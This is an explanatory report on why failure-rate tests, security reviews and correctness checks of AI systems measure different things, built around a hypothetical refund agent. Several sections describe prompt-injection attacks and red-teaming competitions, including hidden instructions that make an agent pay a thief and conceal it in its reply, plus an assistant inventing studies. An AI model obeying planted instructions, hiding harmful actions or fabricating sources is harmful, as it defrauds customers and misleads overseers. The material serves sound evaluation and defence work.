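More testing reduces the uncertainty from a small sample, but it doesn't correct for a biased judge or an unrealistic mix of requests. It also becomes impractical for very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the agent sends one customer's address to another less than once in 100,000 requests, the retailer would need about 300,000 tests without a leak. It then makes more sense to rely partly on the design, for example by giving the agent access to only one customer's record at a time.

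### Why a benchmark score is not a reliability claim

Suppliers often publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. These scores help people compare models and track progress. Zhao argues that these scores alone don't establish reliability, because a score describes performance on selected tasks, while a reliability claim is about the chance of failure in future use.

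Many benchmarks contain deliberately difficult tasks, in proportions that don't match anyone's actual work. A model that scores 70% might do much better on the retailer's mail, or worse if the mail contains many requests of a kind the benchmark leaves out. Zhao points to a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The researchers got substantially different reliability estimates for the same model by changing only the assumed mix of the two sets.

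A benchmark can contribute to a reliability claim if reviewers can show that its tasks and marking suit the intended use. τ-bench looks relevant to the refund agent because it simulates customer service, including refunds, cancellations and booking changes. But work cited by Rabanser and colleagues found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks. Caban reports that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. τ-bench marks an agent by comparing the final state of the database with the expected state, so an idle program can pass whenever the right outcome is to leave a booking unchanged.

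High scores on separate skills are not enough either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and found that competence at individual steps does not reliably add up to success on the whole task. Suppose the refund agent has to read the email, find the order, apply the policy, send the right amount and write a reply. If it gets each of these five steps right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes only about 95% of requests without a mistake, which would miss the retailer's limit by a wide margin.

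### How reliable are AI agents?

Rabanser and colleagues measured how far agents' reliability had improved alongside their accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had survived checking, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. Their twelve measures fall under four headings:

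| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Models often failed tasks that they could also solve. They chose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order |
| Robustness | Five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 20% | Most models coped well with faults and new formats. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
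| Predictability | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Average confidence came closer to the actual success rate. Agents got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA |
| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

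The overall score averages the first three dimensions and keeps safety separate, so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they had more ways to approach a task.

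The researchers designed their measures of reliability to be independent of accuracy. For example, they score robustness to rewording by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. If both accuracies rise by the same proportion, the score stays the same, although the agent now fails less often. Under the older definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure, that agent has become more reliable if the tasks represent its real use. The study therefore shows that newer agents' remaining failures are still hard to anticipate, not that newer agents fail as often as older ones. That unpredictability matters to a retailer deciding whether an agent can work without supervision.

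Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents aren't close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They also say their scores are a working measure and do not replace the classical probability of failure, because the range of tasks agents meet is too open-ended for a settled operational profile to exist. This is probably less true of a refund agent than of a general assistant, because the refund agent's owner has years of mail to draw on.

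Two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, are a narrow basis for a conclusion about the whole industry. The τ-bench sample is especially small. Even if an agent passed all 26 tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 11%, assuming independent and representative tasks. The safety results also depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and validation against human judges is left to future work. For the retailer, the study is more useful as a list of things to test than as a forecast of its own agent's performance.

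### Checking the forecast after launch

A failure rate from before launch is a forecast that the retailer can check against what happens after launch. Pan and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the requests, tool errors, cases in which staff overrule the system, and incidents weighted by severity. They also recommend an established engineering practice called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, in which staff record each failure, find its cause, correct it, and check whether the failure rate has fallen. For an AI system, the correction might be retraining the model, revising its instructions or removing a permission.

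Failure counts can mislead without a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show this with reports from four companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies reported 479 disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, with 224, but it had driven so far that its rate was the lowest, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was 0.593, about seven times as high.

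Trends need similar care. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after the researchers allowed for the unusually large variation between months, they could not distinguish the fall from no change. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved.

If complaints about the refund agent double in December, the retailer should first check whether requests have doubled too. It also shouldn't rely on complaints alone, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain. Regularly checking randomly chosen closed cases would catch some of the errors that no customer reports. Disengagement counts have the same weakness as complaints, since they miss dangerous driving that nobody interrupts.

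### Requests chosen by an opponent

Version A still obeys the hidden line, but it passes this review with an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate because none of the 3,000 emails contained such a line. In the weighted sum, a request with zero probability adds nothing to the failure rate, however badly the agent would handle it.

Zhao warns that attackers who adapt to a system's defences need not follow the operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their study, but Pan and colleagues include expected adversarial conditions in the operating conditions, with tests that use planted instructions and corrupted memory. Such a test could well have exposed Version A. The reviewers still wouldn't know what probability to give the hidden line in their sum, because a thief can keep triggering a fault that honest customers would almost never meet.

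## Why does a low failure rate not show that a system can resist attack?

The 0.1% upper bound on Version A's failure rate applies only to honest mail. It puts almost no limit on how often the agent will fail when a thief writes the emails, because the performance review estimates an average over honest requests and a thief can choose the requests most likely to make the agent fail.

### The average and the worst request

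The performance reviewers' weighted sum, PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x), is an average of the chance of failure on each request, F(x), weighted by how often customers send it, P(x). A thief has no reason to respect those weights and will prefer whichever request is most likely to fail. For the security reviewers, the important quantity is therefore a maximum:

worst case = max F(x), over every request x that the attacker can send

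The threat model determines which requests to include.

The average can be tiny while the maximum is 1. No single request can contribute more to the sum than the sum itself, so P(x) × F(x) is at most PFD, which means that

F(x) ≤ PFD / P(x)

If the agent's failure rate is 0.1%, it can fail on at most one in ten requests of a type that makes up 1% of the mail. But it could fail every time on a type that makes up 0.1% or less. The performance review therefore doesn't show that the agent can resist a thief who sends only requests of a rare type.

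Suppose that one peculiar kind of email always causes a wrong refund, and that honest customers send it once in a million emails. The probability that a random sample of 3,000 emails includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3000 ≈ 0.3%

The reviewers would almost certainly miss the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing an email that triggers it, they would need to review about three million emails, which is 16 years of mail at 500 a day. The retailer could reasonably ignore the fault if all its customers were honest, because it would cause only one wrong refund every five and a half years.

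A thief who discovers the fault can send the same kind of email 100 times tomorrow. The agent also handles its usual 500 requests, so it gets 100 out of 600 wrong, a failure rate of about 17% for the day. The rate rises without any change to the software, because the thief has changed the operational profile to exploit the fault.

The weighted sum assumes that P(x) does not depend on where the agent fails. That is roughly true of honest customers, who don't know which wordings confuse the agent. Thieves choose requests that make the agent fail, so P(x) rises wherever they discover that F(x) is high. No sample of past mail, however large, can show how often people will send an email that nobody has yet had a reason to write.

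### Faults that ordinary use hardly ever reveals

Ordinary users almost never encounter the 5,000-year faults in Adams's study of IBM software, so a reliability engineer with limited time can usually leave them unfixed.

A security engineer can't dismiss these faults so easily. The 5,000 years is an average waiting time when nobody is looking for the fault, and it doesn't measure how hard the fault is to trigger on purpose. As Zhao explains, a design fault in an unchanging conventional program is systematic, meaning that the same input in the same state activates it each time. Its failures look random to an assessor who doesn't know which inputs trigger the fault or which inputs users will send. An attacker can search for a triggering input and choose when to send it.

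Many of these faults probably pose no security risk. One might depend on timing inside the machine that no outsider controls, and another might only misprint a date. So security reviewers have to ask whether anyone in the threat model can trigger each known fault at will, and what that person would gain. They may then rank the faults very differently from how a reliability engineer would.

### A Go program that lost to a weak player

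Even a system with an outstanding record can perform much worse in the worst case than on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and a far better player than any human.

The researchers trained a second program to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the new program learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so its training rewarded it for exploiting that one opponent. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it could not read the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

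An opponent trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its training used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent played Go poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it, but it won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts then learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

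An assessor who had measured KataGo's strength in ordinary games would have correctly reported that it almost never lost to a human. The new opponent took the game into positions that such a sample would hardly ever contain. Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a contest, so a program that plays it well has already had to deal with an opponent trying to win. However, KataGo's opponent in training had nearly always been itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this may have led it to explore other kinds of play less.

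The refund agent's attackers will usually have less access than these researchers did. A thief can't query a private copy of the agent thousands of times a day, and has to learn from its replies. But the Go strategy also worked against programs that the new opponent had never trained against, so an attacker may be able to practise on one system and use what they learn against another.

### Many attempts at a small chance

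The trained opponent beat KataGo nearly every time. An attack on the refund agent can be far less dependable and still pay, because the thief can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the thief has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Although an agent that handles 99% of ordinary requests correctly may be good enough for the retailer, one that blocks 99% of attacks will probably lose money to anyone who sends a few hundred emails. To keep the chance of a success in 300 attempts down to 5%, the agent could let through only about one attack in 5,850.

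The consequences of failure also differ. When the agent mishandles an honest request, a customer suffers, and the retailer hears about some of these cases. When an attack fails, the thief loses only the time it took to write an email. The retailer can make attempts harder, and so reduce k, by limiting how many requests it accepts from one address or by alerting staff to suspicious ones. The reduction is smaller because the organised thief in the threat model has more than one email address.

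The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results. Real attempts are not. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes a test in which staff tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded.

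The table compares this result with figures for three of Anthropic's Claude models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column is calculated from the success rate on one attempt. The tests differ in their attacks and settings, so the rows are not a ranking of the models.

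| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, general prompt injection test (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

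Repetition helped the attacker every time, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because the targets differ. Almost any attempt succeeds against some, while others resist however often the attacker repeats the same attack. CAISI found such differences among its five tasks, and they can be just as large between settings. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. The retailer therefore can't assume that a figure for the model it rents applies to its own agent.

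The formula can also understate the risk. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time and the other 99 never do. A test that reports only the average would give the same score in both cases. In the second case, a thief who tries 100 different attacks once each is certain to find the one that works, and from then on succeeds with every email.

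An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack in response, doesn't need all 100 attempts. If the refund agent replies that it can't pay a new card without a manager's approval, the thief learns to claim that approval in the next email. The chance of success on each attempt now depends on what the thief learned from earlier ones, and it can rise steeply. A tester who multiplies probabilities as if the attempts were independent will miss this.

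### What attackers find when many people try

Public competitions provide the best large-scale evidence of what adaptive human attackers can do to AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and medical records. They could see how an agent responded and try again.

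The participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make an agent break its rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Although that is only about 3.4% of attempts, the participants broke every model repeatedly and achieved every harmful goal the organisers had set. Instructions hidden in third-party material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in chat.

The organisers then selected a set of strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per goal, the attacks made models break the rules on 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten attempts per goal, most models failed on nearly all the goals. These percentages are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked against at least one model. They apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven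 attacks, which is realistic if attackers share what they find.

In a second competition, which focused on hidden instructions, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in settings that included email, code and web pages (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. For example, an attack would have met both conditions if it made a refund agent send money to a thief and then tell the customer that her parcel was on its way.

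The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results.

A failure rate of 0.5% includes all the attempts people made while they were still looking for an attack that worked. Successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same models. A thief who faced a model like Opus 4.5 might therefore start with a chance of about one in 200, but would only have to find a good attack once to have a chance of one in two or better from then on.

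Participants also did not seem to run out of ideas. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition ended. Some of this growth may come from small changes to attacks that had already worked, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates.

These competitions don't predict how often thieves will rob a particular retailer. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the whole conversation before the attack and told them exactly which harmful action to aim for, which a real thief would have to work out. But participants had only one turn to trick the agent, so the results don't cover a thief who builds up a false story over several emails. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results, and four people supplied all the attacks in four of the five most widely reusable groups of attacks. A retailer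 that hires two testers for a week may not get anyone as skilled.

The competitions do show conclusively that each of these models could be broken, because one verified success is enough to prove it. A long run of failed attacks shows only that those particular attackers didn't succeed with the access and time they had. CAISI, which helped analyse the 2026 results, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions are especially useful for models that already resist the known attacks.

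Some newer models are much harder to break, but the improvement is far from universal. In the Gray Swan test that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in its own tests of browser agents, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

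That is strong evidence of progress. But if the retailer treats the 129 scenarios as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still about 2.3%, and this bound applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. A performance review can rely on such statistics because next month's customers will resemble last month's, but the retailer has no guarantee that a future thief will resemble Anthropic's testers.

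### Could the retailer add attacks to the performance test?

One could object that the performance reviewers simply left out an important kind of request. If they added some emails with hidden instructions to the 3,000 ordinary ones, much as Pan and colleagues recommend, a single review would cover both performance and security.

This is worth doing, and it would expose Version A. The retailer could also keep every attack that has worked and rerun them all after each change to the agent, to check that no old weakness has returned.

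Combining the results in one failure rate is a bad idea, though, because the verdict would then depend on how many attacks the reviewers happened to include. Suppose the reviewers add 20 attack emails, and Version A handles all 3,000 ordinary requests correctly but falls for all 20 attacks. Its overall failure rate is 0.66%, with an upper bound of about 0.96%, so it would pass the retailer's 1% limit despite failing every attack. If there were 40 attack emails and it fell for all of them, it would exceed the limit.

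Reporting the attacks separately solves that problem, but a list of known attacks still doesn't adapt to the system as an attacker would. CAISI measured how much this matters on an agent that used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. This version resisted previously tested attacks much better than the one before it, and the strongest standard attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace and holding back the rest for testing. On the held-back tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, including a bank, for which the team had not designed them.

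So the fixed test measured how well the model resisted last year's attacks. The model's developers may well have used those attacks, or similar ones, to improve it, which would make the old attacks a poor sample of future ones.

After Wang and colleagues published their attack on KataGo, its developer added positions based on the attack to the program's training. The defended program never lost to the original opponent, so it would have had a perfect score on a fixed test. Tseng and colleagues then trained the old opponent further against the defended program, and the opponent won up to 92% of games. The extra training took 8% as much computing as the defence had.

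Tseng and colleagues next trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers when it had a modest time to search for good moves. But a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders won 81% of its games against the final one, with less than 5% as much training as that defender. The researchers also rebuilt the program around a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

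The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but by less than the defended version's perfect score against the original opponent suggested. At one superhuman setting, the original opponent had won 97% of games against undefended KataGo, while the retrained one won 65% against the defended version of late 2023. Attackers also needed more computing to beat defended programs when these searched more deeply. This added difficulty matters to a security reviewer because many attackers will give up or choose an easier target.

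Defences for language models have had similar problems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

Adding the new attacks to the retailer's test set would not show that its filter can resist an attacker who adapts to it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark in which an automated attacker adapts to whichever defence it faces, addresses this problem. Training a filter on the attacker's successful emails would help it recognise a wider range of attacks, but the attacker would then repeat the process against the improved filter to look for emails that still get through. The attacker keeps this advantage however large the test set is, because the defender has to choose a filter before the attacker chooses an email.

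A better test therefore gives people or programs a goal and lets them adapt. Anthropic does this with an automated attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked in a web browser, 8.0% of all attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. To interpret such a result, readers need to know how many attempts were allowed and what the percentage counts. A thief would care less about the share of attacks that worked than about the share of environments in which at least one did, and that could be much higher.

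Even an adaptive test covers only the attacks that its testers think of. In the *AutoDojo* experiments, the strongest defences restricted where the details of an action may come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Removing the refund agent's ability to pay a new card, as least privilege already requires, applies the same idea. If that restriction works, no email can get around it, and this conclusion rests on how the payment tool works, not on a sample of emails. A dishonest customer could still talk the agent into an undeserved refund on the card that paid for the order, so the testers would have to keep testing for that.

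## Why does good security not show that a system gives correct results?

Security safeguards control who can use a system, what it can reach and who can change its data. Once the refund agent can pay only the card used for the purchase, a hidden instruction can't send the money to a thief, but Version B will still count the return window from the wrong day. Checking whether an answer is right requires a correct answer to compare it with, and a security review doesn't normally collect those.

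Suppose a customer orders a coat on 1 March and it arrives on 13 March. On 5 April she asks to return it, 23 days after delivery and 35 days after the order. The policy gives her 30 days from delivery, but Version B counts from the order date and rejects the return.

The safeguards all work, and the authorised agent breaks no security rule when it gives an authorised user a fluent, polite but false answer. The agent logs in under its own identity, opens only her order, which it has permission to read, and replies over an encrypted connection. The log links the refusal to her email and records the reason as "outside return window". The alert for a sudden rise in refunds does not trigger, because a refusal pays out nothing.

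### Integrity and correctness

In security, data has "integrity" when nobody has altered it without authorisation, even if it was wrong from the start. Because the word also suggests truth, readers can mistake a finding of integrity for evidence that the data is correct.

Engineers often check integrity with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes one character of the refund policy, the program will almost certainly produce a different string. But suppose the authorised employee who wrote the policy typed "30 days from order" by mistake. The hash will match every morning because the file has not changed, even though the policy is wrong.

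Integrity and correctness can come apart in either direction:

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised change | The agent applies the genuine policy properly | Version B reads the genuine policy and counts from the wrong day |
| Unauthorised change | An intruder corrects a typing mistake in the policy | An intruder rewrites the policy to allow refunds after a year |

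A security reviewer would have to report both intruders, even though one of them improved the agent's decisions, but would have nothing to report about Version B.

Good security is weaker evidence of correct results for a language model than for a conventional database. A database returns what someone stored in it, so protecting a correct record does much to keep the answer correct. A language model generates a new answer each time, and the answer can be false even if every document it used was genuine and accurate. A digital signature on the answer would prove which system sent it and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that it was true.

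Integrity controls do prevent some wrong answers, namely those that result from tampering. Nobody has tampered with Version B.

### 400 wrong decisions without an attacker

If the retailer grows and Version B handles 10,000 ordinary requests a week, its 4% error rate gives

10,000 × 0.04 = 400 wrong decisions a week

With the mix of requests in the performance review, about 270 of these errors would involve late deliveries, 70 ordinary returns and 60 damaged or wrong items. If the errors are independent, the weekly total will be between about 360 and 440 in most weeks. The yearly total would be more than 20,000. In weeks with the December mix, the weekly total would be nearer 790.

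Better defences against attack would not change these numbers, because no attacker sent the requests. The security team could truthfully report a year without a security incident.

Customers might not report many of the errors to the retailer either. The woman with the coat can object only if she knows that the 30 days run from delivery, and the agent has implied otherwise.

### Elsa at the US Food and Drug Administration

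In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff Elsa, an assistant that uses a language model to read, write and summarise. The launch announcement said that Elsa ran in "a high-security GovCloud environment", that all information stayed within the agency, and that the models did not train on data from the companies the FDA regulates. Drug companies had good reason to care about this, because they send the agency confidential research. The announcement also said that Elsa was already speeding up reviews of clinical trial plans, but it gave no figure for how often Elsa's answers were right.

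The public claims about Elsa's security are fairly limited. *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (Regulatory Focus, 2025) reports that the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said at a conference that month that its data and software met the high-impact requirements of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the main law on the security of US agencies' systems. When it released Elsa 4.0 in May, the FDA (2026) said that it had built the tool in a Google Cloud environment rated "FedRAMP High", but that rating applies to the environment. Neither statement is a published assessment of Elsa itself, so they show that the agency vouched for the tool's security, but not that the tool passed a security review.

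In July 2025, CNN reported what six current and former FDA employees had said about using Elsa. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found it helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries. Three said that it made up studies, and employees also said that it misrepresented real research. When they tested it by asking how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, it confidently gave wrong answers. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said. Futurism quotes another employee from the same report as saying that the extra vigilance wasted a lot of time.

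The FDA replied that CNN had mischaracterised its information and taken it out of context, and that the sources included disgruntled former employees and people who had never used Elsa's current version. Gizmodo asked which parts were wrong and got no answer. FDA commissioner Marty Makary told CNN that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff could choose whether to use Elsa, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). The agency did concede that Elsa, like other language models, could hallucinate, or present invented material as fact. Gizmodo attributes the concession to Makary, while The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* attributes it to Walsh.

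Three anonymous accounts, along with the agency's acceptance that Elsa could invent studies, are decent evidence that it did so but poor evidence of how often. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported in the week of the launch that other employees had good experiences, and a later version may well have been better. The FDA would have learned more by testing Elsa on a few hundred representative questions with known answers than from CNN's sources or its own press office. The secure hosting doesn't help show how often Elsa invents studies, because it can make one up inside a government cloud, without leaking anything, for an authorized employee.

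Walsh did describe a safeguard against false answers. When staff use Elsa with a document library, the software forces it to cite those documents, and he said that it therefore "can't hallucinate". He later clarified to Regulatory Focus that it could hallucinate without a library. Forced citations let readers check an answer against its source. But a model can cite a real paper and still misstate its findings, which was one of the employees' complaints. The claim that Elsa can't hallucinate when it has to cite documents therefore needs to be tested, just as an overall error rate would.

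Some of the security measures may even have made Elsa less useful. Walsh said the FDA kept it off the internet because a connected system might accidentally share confidential documents. Some staff noted that its training data ended in April 2024, and the insiders in Futurism's account said it lacked access to documents they needed for drug reviews. Elsa 4.0 has controlled web search, and the agency has begun connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 data sources.

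By 2026, FDA officials were quoting at least one performance figure. They put the accuracy of AI-assisted redaction, the removal of confidential business information before the agency releases documents, at 98%, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). That figure covers one task and can't be applied to summaries of drug research. It also doesn't distinguish between blacking out a harmless sentence and leaving a trade secret visible, which would be a breach of confidentiality caused by an ordinary mistake.

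### The Epic sepsis model

Elsa's critics had anecdotes, but researchers have measured the errors of a much simpler system in detail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a statistical model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

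*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. They compared the alerts with their own definition of sepsis, which combined official surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes and clinical signs. The table gives the results, including some cells calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

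| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case. The model was right for about 80% of stays, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%.

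Those figures depend on the hospital's alert threshold, so researchers also measure discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Michigan researchers found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

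Much of the difference came from the definition of a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. Warnings about patients whom doctors are already treating improve a model's validation results but are of little use on the ward. Only 183 of the 843 cases the model caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

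Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define and time sepsis. But later evidence from other hospitals was closer to Michigan's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, so the operational profile matters for a sepsis model as it does for a refund agent.

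None of these studies assessed the model's security, so they can't show that it passed a security review. The explanations they give for its errors involve definitions, predictors and patients, not tampering. Leaving aside any medical-device rules, a hospital could have confirmed that only authorised staff saw the scores and that nobody had altered the records behind them, and still not have known that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

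The 2021 figures describe the original model. In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background for comparison. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

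False alarms remained common. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

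Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new one.

### What safeguards do for honest mistakes

A security engineer could object that this distinction is too sharp, because permissions, logs and the ability to undo changes also protect an organisation from its own errors. If the refund agent can't pay more than 50 pounds without a person's approval, neither a thief nor a misplaced decimal point can make it send 5,000 without that approval. Permissions also help when an agent exceeds its authority and no attacker is involved.

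This is right, and it is a good reason to install such safeguards even where nobody expects an attack. What they limit is the cost of each mistake. For wrong payments, the total loss in a week can't exceed

number of requests × share wrongly paid × largest possible loss per payment

The cap limits the loss on each wrongly paid request to 50 pounds. With 10,000 requests, the most the retailer could lose is 5,000 pounds if it wrongly pays 1% of them, 20,000 pounds at 4% and 100,000 pounds at 20%. The cap is the same in all three cases, so the retailer can only find out which one applies through a performance review. Without any measurement, it knows only that the loss won't exceed 500,000 pounds, which isn't much help in planning.

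A cap on the weekly total would give a firmer limit. But once the agent's mistakes had used up the allowance, honest customers would have to wait for their refunds, and nobody would know how long because the agent's error rate had not been measured.

Permissions limit what a system can do, but many serious errors are failures to act. The Epic sepsis model, for example, had little power to do damage directly, because it only produced a score and people decided on the treatment. No restriction on its permissions would have raised an alert for any of the 1,709 sepsis cases it missed. Clinicians' own judgment protected those patients.

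Version B's log contains all 400 wrong decisions, but nothing in it distinguishes them from the other 9,600. To detect the errors, someone has to take a sample and work out what each decision should have been. A reviewer who checked 100 randomly chosen cases a week would find about four errors on average, and would have less than a 2% chance of finding none. The logging that the security team asked for makes this check much easier, but the check is part of the performance review.

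Rollback (restoring an earlier version of the software or data) depends on someone noticing the problem. Suppose an update introduced the return-window fault and the retailer found it after three weeks. Restoring the old version would stop new errors at once, but about 1,200 customers would already have received wrong decisions. The retailer could reopen those cases if its logs were good enough, but it couldn't easily win back a customer who had given up and thrown the coat away.

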